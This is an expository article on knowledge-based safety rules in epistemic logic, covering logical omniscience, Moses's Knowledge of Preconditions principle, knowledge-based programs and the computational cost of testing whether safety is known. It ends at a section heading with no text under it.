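# Knowledge-based safety rules for reasoners that cannot derive all consequences of their beliefs

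## What the rule says and what it assumes about the reasoner

Under a knowledge-based safety rule, whether an agent may act depends on what it knows. An electrician may touch a wire only if she knows that the power is off, and a signaller may clear a train only if he knows that the track ahead is empty. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Yoram Moses (2016) imagines a bank whose cash machines may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When one machine loses contact with the rest of the bank, it turns away Alice, even though she has plenty of money. The bank's requirement mentions only balances, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance could pay someone with no money, so it has to know that a customer has enough before it pays.

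The usual tools for making such rules exact come from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G.H. von Wright began the formal study of the subject in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* gave it the interpretation that philosophers, economists and computer scientists still build on. As is well known, this interpretation fits only agents that know everything that follows from what they know, and no person or program does. An electrician can know all the facts that show a wire to be live and still not conclude that it is.

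### The rule as a formula

Write doesᵢ(a) for "agent i performs action a", safe(a) for "action a is safe", and Kᵢφ for "agent i knows that φ", where φ stands for any statement. The known-safe rule is then

> doesᵢ(a) → Kᵢ safe(a)

Under the rule, agent i does a only if it knows that a is safe. Knowing that an action is safe allows the agent to take it but does not oblige it to. Someone also has to define safe(a) for the case at hand, for instance as "the pressure stays under the limit".

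The no-known-danger rule is weaker than this one and easy to confuse with it. It permits an action unless the agent knows that the action is unsafe, or in symbols, doesᵢ(a) → ¬Kᵢ ¬safe(a). The two rules agree whenever the agent knows whether the action is safe. When the agent doesn't know, only the weaker rule permits the action. Under that rule, the disconnected cash machine would have paid Alice, but it would also have paid a customer with an empty account.

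"Safety" here is a property of actions, unlike the "safety condition" in the theory of knowledge, which applies to beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, defenders of that condition hold that someone knows a proposition only if they could not easily have believed it falsely.

### Knowledge as truth in every situation the information leaves open

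The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the K in the formula with the example of Zoe, who wants to feed the hens but will go out only if there is no dog in the yard. There are four possibilities, which logicians call possible worlds: a hen and a dog, a hen alone, a dog alone, or neither. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has good hearing, and the hen always clucks while the dog never barks. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. If she follows the known-safe rule, she stays indoors, even though there is no dog in the yard.

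In general, Kᵢφ is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that agent i cannot tell apart from w. This is possible-worlds knowledge, and K always stands for it. In computer science, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if its local state is the same in both. For Moses, the local state holds all the information the agent may use when it chooses an action, such as the contents of its memory or a record of everything it has observed.

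Under this definition, a ten-line program can know things. Moses raises the objection that such a program has no thoughts or doubts, and answers that an outside observer ascribes knowledge to it based on the information it holds. K therefore describes what a local state rules out, and does not imply that the agent has done any reasoning.

Zoe's case also illustrates two other principles. Positive introspection means that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Negative introspection means that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Negative introspection is much more contested, and Hintikka rejected it.

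### Why such an agent knows every consequence

Take an agent and the set of worlds that its information leaves open. Suppose that it knows φ, and that it also knows that φ implies ψ. By the definition, both statements are true in every world in the set. Pick any one of those worlds. Since φ is true there, and "if φ then ψ" is true there, ψ must be true there as well. The same holds whichever world one picks, so ψ is true throughout the set, and the agent knows ψ. In symbols:

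> (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

This is closure under implication. The same argument applies to ψ and to each later conclusion, so the agent knows everything that can be reached by a chain of such steps, however long.

The agent also knows every tautology, whatever information it has, including tautologies too long for anybody to read. A tautology is a statement true on logical grounds alone, such as "the valve is open or it is not". It is true in every world, and so in every world that the agent's information leaves open. The agent also knows every statement logically equivalent to one it knows, because equivalent statements are true in exactly the same worlds and K depends only on worlds. For example, an agent that knows "the valve is shut" also knows every ten-page formula equivalent to it.

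Logical omniscience means knowing all logical truths and all logical consequences of what one knows, though usage varies a little. Moreno (1998) reserves "logically omniscient" for agents that believe every tautology and calls agents with deductively closed beliefs "perfect reasoners", while *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) uses omniscience more broadly to include closure under conjunction and disjunction as well.

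A more modest choice of worlds does not remove the problem. The introspection principles depend on the properties of the relation "cannot tell apart", so a logician who rejects them can change the relation. But closure under implication holds for any relation, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, anyone who models knowledge with worlds and a relation between them has to accept it.

Assuming that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows can lead to absurd results. Rohit Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, observes that a person who knows the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would know all its theorems. In a more practical example from security, Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that analysts often want to reason about an adversary who cannot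 factor a large number. An omniscient adversary who saw the number would know its factors, because they follow from it by arithmetic.

Standard epistemic logic makes another simplification that is easily confused with this one. Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Knowledge on a Budget* that it usually assumes gathering evidence takes no resources, and they attach to each piece of evidence the budgets that would suffice to obtain it. These budgets cover gathering evidence, but an agent can have made every observation it needs and still not have worked out what those observations together imply.

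### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he granted that one cannot infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He first responded by calling the denial of a distant consequence of what someone knows "indefensible" rather than inconsistent, because "inconsistent" has overtones of dishonesty. Critics replied that the fault lies in the person's limited capacity to reason, not in the statement. Mark Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) examines two responses of this kind from Hintikka and concludes that neither succeeds.

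In the same book, Hintikka also considers reading K as "what follows from the agent's knowledge" instead of the knowledge itself, as Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) note in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*. Hintikka did not favour this reading, but it has lasted better. Hector Levesque took it up in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). He called what follows from an agent's beliefs its implicit beliefs, and argued that explicit beliefs, the ones the agent actually holds, need a different logic. Knowledge can be divided in the same way. Possible-worlds knowledge is implicit, and explicit knowledge is what the agent has actually derived or can produce when asked.

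The idealised logic could describe what agents believe or only the consequences of what they believe. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pressed this question in the 1990s, and both readings have problems. If the logic describes belief itself, it is false of every real agent, and the error is hard to dismiss as a harmless simplification. In a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, Stalnaker objects that computation would make no sense as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent, so the simplification leaves out something essential to rationality. If the logic describes only consequences, it can be accurate, but an agent cannot simply look up the consequences of its beliefs when it has to act. Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same assumption in standard Bayesianism, the theory of rational degrees of belief, which treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible. He is not sure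 that anyone can drop the assumption without committing to details of how the agent stores what it knows.

The second answer is still useful for safety rules because it separates two kinds of ignorance that need different remedies. When Kᵢ safe(a) is false, the action is unsafe in at least one situation compatible with the agent's information. More reasoning cannot rule out that situation, so the agent needs more information. When Kᵢ safe(a) is true but the agent has not derived it, the agent may not need another sensor reading. The agent, or someone on its behalf, has to reason further.

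### Sound and complete reasoners

How far explicit knowledge reaches depends on the reasoner. A sound reasoner is one whose positive conclusions are always true, given its information: whenever it concludes φ, Kφ holds. A complete reasoner reaches every conclusion its information supports: whenever Kφ holds, it concludes φ. (Logicians use the same two words of proof systems, where they relate what a system can prove to what is true in a class of models.)

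Halpern and Pucella model the reasoner as an algorithm that receives a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". If the algorithm is sound, "Yes" guarantees that the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible, "No" guarantees that it is false in at least one of them, and "?" guarantees nothing. So a "No" to "opening this valve is safe" means that the agent's information does not establish safety, but the valve may still be safe to open.

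Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that answers "?" to every question is sound. A controller that acted only on this algorithm's "Yes" answers would never act, so it would never break the known-safe rule.

### Two pumps and a valve

A small example shows the gap between K and explicit knowledge. A controller, which may be a person or a program, has to decide whether to open a valve in a plant with two pumps. It knows that opening the valve is safe if the pressure is low. Let p stand for "pump 1 is running", q for "pump 2 is running" and s for "the pressure is low". The controller has three more pieces of information:

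- p ∨ q: at least one of the pumps is running. (Perhaps a shared meter shows that something is drawing power, but not which pump.)
- p → s: if pump 1 is running, the pressure is low.
- q → s: if pump 2 is running, the pressure is low.

Three statements that can each be true or false give eight possible worlds.

| Pump 1 running (p) | Pump 2 running (q) | Pressure low (s) | What excludes this world |
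|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | nothing |
| yes | yes | no | p → s and q → s |
| yes | no | yes | nothing |
| yes | no | no | p → s |
| no | yes | yes | nothing |
| no | yes | no | q → s |
| no | no | yes | p ∨ q |
| no | no | no | p ∨ q |

Three worlds remain, and the pressure is low in all of them. The controller knows s in the possible-worlds sense, so it knows that opening the valve is safe.

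Now suppose that the controller has no logical axioms and can make only one kind of inference, modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". To derive s, it needs p to use with p → s, or q to use with q → s. It has only the information that one or the other is true, so it cannot derive s. The controller is sound, since modus ponens never derives a falsehood from truths, but it is not complete.

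The missing step is reasoning by cases. If pump 1 is running, the pressure is low. If it is not, pump 2 must be running, and the pressure is again low. Klassen and colleagues measure the effort of an inference by how deeply such suppositions must be nested, and by that measure the controller is one case split short of concluding that the pressure is low.

People miss this step too. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, discuss a puzzle that Levesque devised. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Over 80% of subjects answer wrongly, most of them saying that it cannot be determined. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Baldi and Hosni suspect that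 the puzzle was worded to produce the mistake, so we can't infer from the figure how often people make it in ordinary work. The result does show that missing one case split is enough to make people say they lack information when they have all they need.

Whether the controller may open the valve now depends on what "knows" means in the known-safe rule. The controller may open it if the rule means K, but must leave it shut if the rule means explicit knowledge, even though the meter readings and the facts in memory are the same in both cases. The rule's wording can specify which is meant. If the wording is "Open the valve only if the controller's information guarantees low pressure", an engineer can check the condition from outside by going through the eight worlds, but this controller cannot confirm it for itself. If the wording is "Open the valve only if the controller has derived that the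 pressure is low", the controller can apply the condition itself, and an inspector can check it afterwards if the controller logs its inferences.

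## Why a safety requirement is also a requirement to know

Most safety requirements concern only the state of the world. An engineer may require that a valve never open unless the pressure is low, without mentioning what the controller knows. This still restricts the controller's knowledge, because Moses proved that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must also know that it holds whenever it performs the action (the Knowledge of Preconditions principle). Requiring that an action never be unsafe therefore also imposes the known-safe rule, at least for possible-worlds knowledge.

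### Runs, points and conscious actions

The proof needs a model that includes time. A run is one complete history that a system could have, giving the state of everything in the system at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system R is the set of all possible runs, and a point (r, t) is time t in run r. Points serve as the possible worlds in the definition of K. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both.

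A condition φ is necessary for an action a if φ is true at every point in R where the agent performs a, including points in runs that never happen. A cash machine that has only ever paid customers who had money in their accounts still violates the bank's requirement if, in some possible run, it pays a customer who has none.

Moses calls an action conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind. Every action of a deterministic program is conscious if the program gets a turn at every time step.

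### The proof

Let φ be a necessary condition for a conscious action a, and suppose that agent i performs a at some point (r, t) without knowing φ.

1. Since the agent does not know φ at (r, t), there is a point (r′, t′) where its local state is the same and φ is false.
2. Since a is conscious and the local state is the same, the agent also performs a at (r′, t′).
3. So the agent performs a at a point where φ is false, which contradicts the assumption that φ is necessary for a.

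The agent therefore never performs a without knowing φ. In symbols, if doesᵢ(a) → φ is true at every point in R, then so is doesᵢ(a) → Kᵢφ.

The converse also holds. Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that acts only when it knows φ acts only when φ is true. For conscious actions, then, "never do a when it is unsafe" and the known-safe rule allow the same behaviour. If an agent following the no-known-danger rule ever acts without knowing that the action is safe, then in some possible run it takes the same action and the action is unsafe.

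The argument doesn't depend on clocks, networks or the kind of agent, and Moses expects it to hold well beyond computing. A jellyfish that never stings its own flesh must be able to tell its flesh from other things. If a legal system never jails an innocent person, its judges must know that the people they jail are guilty. Real courts require less than knowledge of guilt, and *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) proves a counterpart of the principle for requirements that only have to hold with high probability.

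### The disconnected cash machine

The proof shows why the disconnected machine had to turn Alice away. In the actual run, r, the machine's local state holds her card details, the amount she asked for and the fact that the bank has not replied. In another possible run, r′, Alice emptied her account that morning and the connection fails in the same way. The machine's local state is the same in both runs, so if it paid in r it would also pay in r′, which would break the bank's requirement.

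The bank has to get more information to the machine or change the requirement. Many banks change the requirement by letting a disconnected machine pay out up to a fixed limit and recovering any overdraft later. During an outage in August 2023, Bank of Ireland prioritized keeping cards working for cash and shopping, although customers could not check their balances, according to its *Service Disruption* page. Grantham-Philips (2023) reported in *Social media frenzy about ‘free money’ at Bank of Ireland ATMs* that some customers withdrew money they did not have. They could take out up to €500 with a card, or up to €1,000 by first transferring funds to another account.

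The theorem also applies to a limit on payments to a customer. A machine that must not exceed the limit has to know how much the customer has already received. Its own records show this if the limit applies to each machine separately. If the limit covers all machines together, a disconnected machine cannot know the total because it doesn't know what the others have paid.

What an agent learns from a message also depends on which runs are possible. In another of Moses's examples, four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Agent 1 has 75, and agent 2 reports that its own number is 100. Agent 1 cannot print 100 if agent 3 might have 150. It can if the agents follow a protocol in which each one, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has received, because 100 is then the largest number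 among agents 2 to 4. But if agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent, even knowing all four numbers is not enough.

An agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose that all agents start together, every message takes one clock tick, and agents forward any number larger than those they have already sent. If agent 1 receives "100" at time 1, knows that no agent is more than three steps away, and receives nothing more by time 3, it knows that 100 is the maximum.

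### Several agents in order

When several agents have to act in a fixed order, the principle applies to each of them. Suppose three workers have to cut a gas pipe safely. Worker 1 closes the supply, worker 2 vents the pipe and worker 3 cuts it. Workers 2 and 3 may not act until the previous worker has acted, and worker 1 may not act until the supervisor has ordered a shutdown. Let ψ stand for "the supervisor has ordered a shutdown".

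By the theorem, worker 1 must know ψ before closing the supply. Before venting the pipe, worker 2 must know that worker 1 has closed the supply. Since worker 1 closes it only when he knows ψ, worker 2 then knows that worker 1 knew ψ. Worker 3 must know that worker 2 has vented the pipe, and so knows that worker 2 knew that worker 1 knew ψ. Moses proves that, in general, the j-th agent in such a sequence can act only if KⱼKⱼ₋₁…K₁ψ holds. The proof assumes that the actions are conscious, that ψ stays true once it is true, and that each agent remembers having acted, which requires only one bit of memory.

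This nested knowledge comes from deductive closure. Worker 3 may know that the pipe has been vented without ever having thought about what worker 1 knew. The theorem still gives K₃K₂K₁ψ, because K₂K₁ψ follows from what worker 3 knows about the procedure.

Nested knowledge is necessary for acting in sequence but not always sufficient. If worker 2 knows that worker 1 knew about the order but delays venting the pipe, worker 3 could learn that worker 2 has this knowledge and cut before the pipe is vented. If all the workers act as soon as they have the required knowledge, they act in the right sequence, and Moses shows that no protocol with the same communication can be faster.

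Where messages can take any amount of time and nobody has a clock, such knowledge requires a chain of messages that passes through the agents in order. The reason is a theorem that Nataf and Moses prove in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers* (2026). For any moment in one agent's history, everything that no chain of messages connects to that moment could have happened later, by any amount of time, without any agent noticing. So if no chain leads from the venting to the cutting, there is a run that looks the same to all three workers in which worker 3 cuts the pipe before worker 2 has vented it. With clocks and limits on delivery times, agents can also learn from the passage of time, and a looser structure called a centipede replaces the message chain (Ben-Zvi and Moses, *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks*, 2013).

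### Several agents at once

Moses concludes that agents can act simultaneously only if the preconditions are common knowledge among them, which is a much stronger requirement than each agent knowing them. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 may change two copies of a database only at the same instant, and only if φ is true. Any condition necessary for one agent's action is then necessary for the other's, because neither action happens without the other. By the theorem, K₁φ is necessary for agent 1's action, and so for agent 2's as well. Applying the theorem to agent 2 makes K₂K₁φ necessary for both actions, applying it to agent 1 again makes K₁K₂K₁φ necessary, and so on without end.

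Zamir and Moses describe two agents, Alice and Bob, whose messages each have a 10% chance of getting lost. No protocol can get them to attack together and ensure that neither ever attacks alone. A rule that requires two people to act at the same moment may therefore be impossible to follow over an unreliable line, while a rule that requires one to act after the other confirms needs only one message to arrive.

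### When the local state does not settle the action

Step 2 of the proof fails if an agent can act differently at two points where its local state is the same, for example by choosing at random. Zamir and Moses consider an agent that performs either a or a different action, each with probability ½, from the same local state. The condition "the agent is performing a" is trivially necessary for a, but the agent does not know that it holds before the choice, because its information leaves both actions open.

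The theorem still holds if φ does not depend on the outcome of the random choice. Suppose a controller cannot tell whether the pressure is low and tosses a coin to decide whether to open a valve. The coin could land the same way when the pressure is high, so the controller could open the valve then too. Zamir and Moses show that their results hold for every condition that depends only on what has happened so far. Conditions about the future are harder to handle, such as when the action is sending a message and the condition is about what the recipient does next.

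Uncertain scheduling causes a similar problem. In an asynchronous system, the environment decides when each process gets a turn, and a process that is waiting may have the same local state as one that is about to move. Having the turn is a necessary condition for everything a process does, yet the process may never know before it acts that it has the turn. Moses therefore excludes asynchronous systems from the theorem, but notes that variants of it cover them. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the principle for deterministic protocols in which the same local state leads to the same action whenever the process is active.

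When agents can be faulty, the principle can turn a reasonable requirement into one that no agent can meet. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that may fail in arbitrary ways, including by recording events that never happened. In a broad class of such systems, an agent can never know that an event really took place, or that it is working correctly, because for any local state there is a possible run in which everything in the agent's memory is fake. An agent required to sound an alarm only if there really is a fire could therefore never sound it.

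*Communication Modalities* (Kuznets 2024) recommends a weaker trigger from earlier work by Moses, Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ), which means the agent knows that if it is working correctly, φ is true. This guarantees φ only when the agent acting on it is correct, but a faulty agent may ignore its rules anyway. A rule for a fallible controller should state the assumption that the controller is working correctly, and somebody else has to deal with the case in which it is not. Reports from other agents raise the same difficulty. If at most f agents can be faulty, the same report from f + 1 different agents is enough, because at least one of them must be correct.

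### Having the information and detecting it

Moses ascribes knowledge even to the switch of a bed lamp, which "knows" that the lamp is not lit when the switch is in the OFF position. The switch computes nothing, and Moses says that this definition of knowledge is "not sensitive to the computational complexity of determining what ...".

The controller with two pumps leaves the valve shut because it cannot reason by cases. An engineer could do that reasoning in advance and replace the controller with a one-line program that opens the valve if the shared meter shows that something is drawing power. This program does not represent pressure, but it opens the valve only when at least one pump is running, and the pressure is then low. So by the theorem, the program knows that the pressure is low whenever it opens the valve.

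Both controllers meet the safety requirement, though only one ever opens the valve. The theorem guarantees that an agent that meets the requirement has the necessary information in its local state whenever it acts, but not that an agent with the information will recognise what follows from it. Moses therefore gives designers two tasks, getting the information to the agent and making sure that the agent detects that it knows. The designer of a lamp switch or a one-line program can do the detecting beforehand. An agent that faces too many situations for anyone to work through in advance has to do it while running, which can take a great deal of computation.

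For conscious actions, then, "open the valve only if the pressure is low" and "open the valve only if the controller's information guarantees that the pressure is low" are equivalent. A third rule, "open the valve only if the controller has derived that the pressure is low", is stricter and would forbid the one-line program from ever opening the valve. An engineer can check either of the first two rules from outside by confirming that the pressure is low at every point in the model where the controller opens the valve.

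The result of this check depends on which runs are listed. In the ON position, Moses's switch knows that the lamp is lit if and only if no run contains a burnt-out lamp. If pump 2 can run while the pressure is high and the engineer has left those runs out of the model, the check will wrongly attribute knowledge to the controller, and the valve may open at high pressure.

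## What it costs to find out whether safety is known

A designer can write the known-safe rule into an agent's program as the instruction "if K(safe) then do a". Computer scientists call programs with such knowledge tests knowledge-based programs, and Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed their theory in the 1990s. A machine cannot in general run the instruction directly, because K(safe) is a statement about every possible run of the system and the machine has only its local state. Someone has to replace the test with an ordinary condition the machine can compute. Depending on the problem, computing that condition can be trivial, extremely slow or impossible.

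### A test that depends on the program containing it

Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* compares two programs that each repeat one instruction forever. One adds 1 to y if x = 0, and the other adds 1 to y if the agent knows that x = 0, written K(x = 0). If the agent can read x, the programs behave identically. If it can read only y, and x might have any value, the second program never adds anything. But if x is 0 in every possible run, the agent knows that x = 0 without reading it, and the second program adds 1 at every step. In the last two cases the agent starts with the same local state, and only the set of possible runs differs.

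The definition looks circular because what the agent knows depends on the program's runs, the runs depend on the agent's actions, and its actions depend on what it knows. The usual answer, described in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010), is to treat a knowledge-based program as a specification that ordinary programs may or may not meet. An ordinary program has a concrete condition on the local state where the specification has a knowledge test. Checking whether it implements the specification means listing all its runs and testing whether, throughout those runs, the condition is true exactly when the agent knows the fact in question.

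*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* credits Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi with the result that a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one or many. Suppose two cars always reach a narrow crossing at the same moment and cannot communicate. Each has the program "go if you know that the other car is waiting, and otherwise wait". The cars could behave in four ways.

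| Car 1 | Car 2 | Does this fit the program? |
|---|---|---|
| goes | waits | Yes: car 1 knows that car 2 waits, and car 2 knows that car 1 goes |
| waits | goes | Yes, for the same reason with the cars swapped |
| goes | goes | No: neither car knows that the other is waiting, so both should wait |
| waits | waits | No: each car knows that the other is waiting, so both should go |

The program has two implementations, and both are safe. But if the maker of car 1 chooses the first and the maker of car 2 chooses the second, both cars go and collide. The makers also need a convention about who goes first.

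Some programs have no implementation. Suppose only one pump can draw water from a reserve tank, and its program is "draw water at noon if you know that the tank will be full at midnight, and otherwise don't". If the pump draws water, the tank will not be full, so it should not have drawn any. If it never draws water, it knows that the tank will be full, so it should draw some. A pump that never draws water complies with the known-safe rule, but the program also requires it to draw water whenever it knows that the tank will be full.

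In both examples, the test concerns what an agent is about to do. If all agents share a clock and the tests concern only what has already happened, the program has exactly one implementation. The runs up to noon determine what each agent knows at noon, which determines what it does next, and so on. Halpern notes that many knowledge-based programs of interest meet conditions that guarantee a single implementation.

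Finding a concrete condition that matches the knowledge test can still take work. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) describes a partly automated method. An engineer guesses a condition, and a model checker, a program that examines every state of a finite model, compares it with the knowledge test. The engineer revises the guess until the two agree. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) gives an algorithm for a single agent that remembers all its observations in a finite environment. The algorithm decides whether any program can meet a requirement about knowledge and time, and constructs one if so.

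### More information can change what the agent does

Narrowing the possible starting states of an ordinary program only removes runs, so whatever was true in every run stays true. Sanders pointed out that this can fail for knowledge-based programs. In Halpern's example, y never reaches 1 when x might have any value, but it does when x is certain to be 0. Sanders thought this failure of monotonicity violated one of the most basic properties of programs.

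Halpern replies that whether monotonicity holds depends on what it means to satisfy a requirement under an initial condition. It holds if the program has to meet the requirement for every set of starting states that fits the condition, but fails if one considers only the largest such set, as Sanders did. Halpern argues that the properties lost in this way are either unimportant or ought to be lost.

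This seems right for safety tests. If a controller opens a valve only when it knows that the pressure is low, the valve never opens at high pressure, whatever the starting states. In a plant with poor gauges, the valve may also never open at all, but only because the controller never knows that the pressure is low. An engineer who watched that controller for a year would have no evidence that the valve would stay shut in a plant with better gauges.

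More information can also stop an agent from learning something. In Halpern's example, the muddy children puzzle, two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks each child whether she knows that she is muddy. At first both answer "No". Child 2 can then reason that if her own forehead were clean, child 1 would have seen this and answered "Yes", so she must be muddy. If the father says "Child 1 is muddy" instead, child 1 answers "Yes" whatever she sees, so child 2 never finds out about herself. If child 2 were waiting to know this before acting, she would wait forever after the more informative announcement.

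### Cars at an intersection without traffic lights

Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, work out a safety case in full. Cars queue in several lanes, and each has a particular exit. A table lists which pairs of moves are compatible, meaning that two cars can make them at the same time without colliding. In each round, the car at the front of each lane either goes or waits. The cars must never make incompatible moves together, and every car must eventually get through. Any number of cars may arrive, in any order.

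The design starts from a policy, which specifies the permitted moves in each round and never permits two that conflict. Ordinary traffic lights are an example. Each car then runs this program:

> if Kᵢ(car i is at the front of its lane and its move is permitted) then go, else wait

If the cars share a clock, the program has exactly one implementation, and it is safe. A car that goes knows that its move is permitted, so the move is permitted, and permitted moves never conflict. Alpturer and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe protocol in which only cars at the front go implements this program for some conflict-free policy. As with the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, anyone who designs such a protocol builds in a test for knowledge, even without mentioning knowledge.

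Under a traffic-light policy, a car only has to read the clock, but it may wait at a red light while nobody crosses. A second program therefore lets a car go without a green light if it knows that its move is compatible with those of every car going on green and every car going with higher priority. Priority rotates among the lanes. This order also removes the problem of the two cars at the narrow crossing, because each car's test depends only on cars earlier in the order, so the actions can be worked out one lane at a time.

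In the simplest version there are no lights, only the rotating priority. Alpturer and colleagues prove that a car without a radio can carry out the knowledge test as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of moves that other cars might make.
2. Go through the lanes with higher priority, in order. For each lane, add every move that is compatible with all the moves listed for earlier lanes.
3. Go if the car's own move is compatible with everything on the list, and otherwise wait.

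The list can leave out moves that conflict with earlier ones, because a car about to make such a move would fail the same test and wait. The procedure amounts to a set of traffic lights. If the cars have radios, the car at the front of each lane broadcasts its intended move, and the others consider only that move instead of every move a car in that lane might make.

Suppose lane A has priority over lane B, and a car in B is due to go straight. Its path conflicts with that of a car from A going straight, but not with that of one turning right. Without a radio, the car in B has to wait even if lane A is empty. With a radio, it can go if a car in A transmits that it is turning right. If the car in B receives no message, it still has to wait, because lane A may be empty or may contain a car with a broken transmitter. The radios therefore help most when the intersection is crowded.

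Each version is optimal in the sense that no other safe protocol using the same information can always let through the same cars plus at least one more in the first round where it differs from that version.

For a given intersection, the test takes a few comparisons. The hard part was proving that those comparisons agree with K for every arrival schedule and every pattern of transmitter failures in the model. The proof assumes that all cars follow the protocol and that no car breaks down and blocks its lane. Alpturer and colleagues leave the case of drivers who cheat to get through sooner to future work.

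### Searching all the possibilities

Few problems have such a convenient structure. In general, an agent's information might be any collection of statements about valves, pumps and gauges. The obvious test is to check every possible world, which was easy for the controller with two pumps because there were only eight. But 30 yes-or-no facts give about a billion worlds, and 300 give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe.

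Complexity theory describes how the time an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A combination that works is the evidence. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence.

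Testing whether a conclusion follows from information in propositional logic is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP. We can show that an agent does not know an action is safe by giving one world that fits the agent's information and in which the action is unsafe. Showing that the agent does know requires ruling out every such world, and nobody has found a kind of proof for this that is always short.

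Players of the computer game Minesweeper follow the known-safe rule whenever they refuse to guess. Each number they uncover on the grid is the count of mines in the neighbouring squares. Richard Kaye proved in 2000 that deciding whether any arrangement of mines fits the visible numbers is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as SAT. On a real board some arrangement always fits, so the player instead has to decide whether the content of any covered square can be inferred. Allan Scott, Ulrike Stege and Iris van Rooij proved in 2011 that this problem is coNP-complete.

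### Short plans with long deductions

Someone could do the deductions in advance, as the engineer did for the controller with two pumps. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) examines how much computation this takes. In its example, a machine has three components, and the agent knows that component 1 works if and only if components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of 2 and 3 is broken. For each component, the agent's plan is to test it if the agent does not know whether it works, and to repair it if the agent knows it is broken.

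Working through the deductions beforehand gives a plan without knowledge tests. The agent repairs component 1 without testing it, because it must be broken. It then tests component 2. If 2 works, 3 must be broken, so the agent repairs 3 without a test. If 2 is broken, the agent repairs it, then tests 3 and repairs 3 if it is broken. At each branch, this plan uses only the result of the latest test.

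Such a translation always exists for a given starting point, but it can be exponentially longer than the original. Lang and Zanuttini prove this exponential growth for plans without loops, assuming a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. They construct a short knowledge-based plan that reads a formula and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. A polynomial-length translation of this plan would amount to a fast method for solving SAT. The designer therefore has to accept either hard deductions while the agent runs or, in some cases, an enormous plan.

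For plans with loops, the gap does not depend on any conjecture. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. An agent's knowledge corresponds to a non-empty set of these worlds, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 such sets. Some short knowledge-based plans run for that many steps before stopping, which is more than four billion steps for n = 5. A plan of similar length that branches only on the latest observation has far fewer distinct configurations, so in a run that long it would have to repeat one and would never stop.

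Loops also make a plan much harder to check before use. According to Lang and Zanuttini (2012), verifying that a knowledge-based plan with loops always reaches its goal can take memory exponential in the length of the plan, even if P = NP. For plans without loops, verification is in a class only one level above NP and coNP, so a designer who wants others to be able to check a plan has good reason to avoid loops.

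### When the action is to run a program

Sometimes the action is running a program, which is safe only if the program never does a particular thing, such as opening the valve. No algorithm can decide this for every program. For any program M that does not touch the valve, we can write a new program that runs M and opens the valve if M stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether the new program opens the valve could also determine whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

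Possible-worlds knowledge and explicit knowledge differ most when an agent has the full text of a deterministic program and its input. This information settles what the program will do, so in the possible-worlds sense the agent always knows whether running the program is safe. However, no algorithm can work out the answer in every case.

Rice's theorem rules out a reasoner that is both sound and complete for all programs, but a sound reasoner can still recognise many safe programs and answer "?" for the rest. If a program has a fixed amount of memory, a checker can in principle decide whether it is safe by going through all its states, although each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states.

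### Acting together as early as possible

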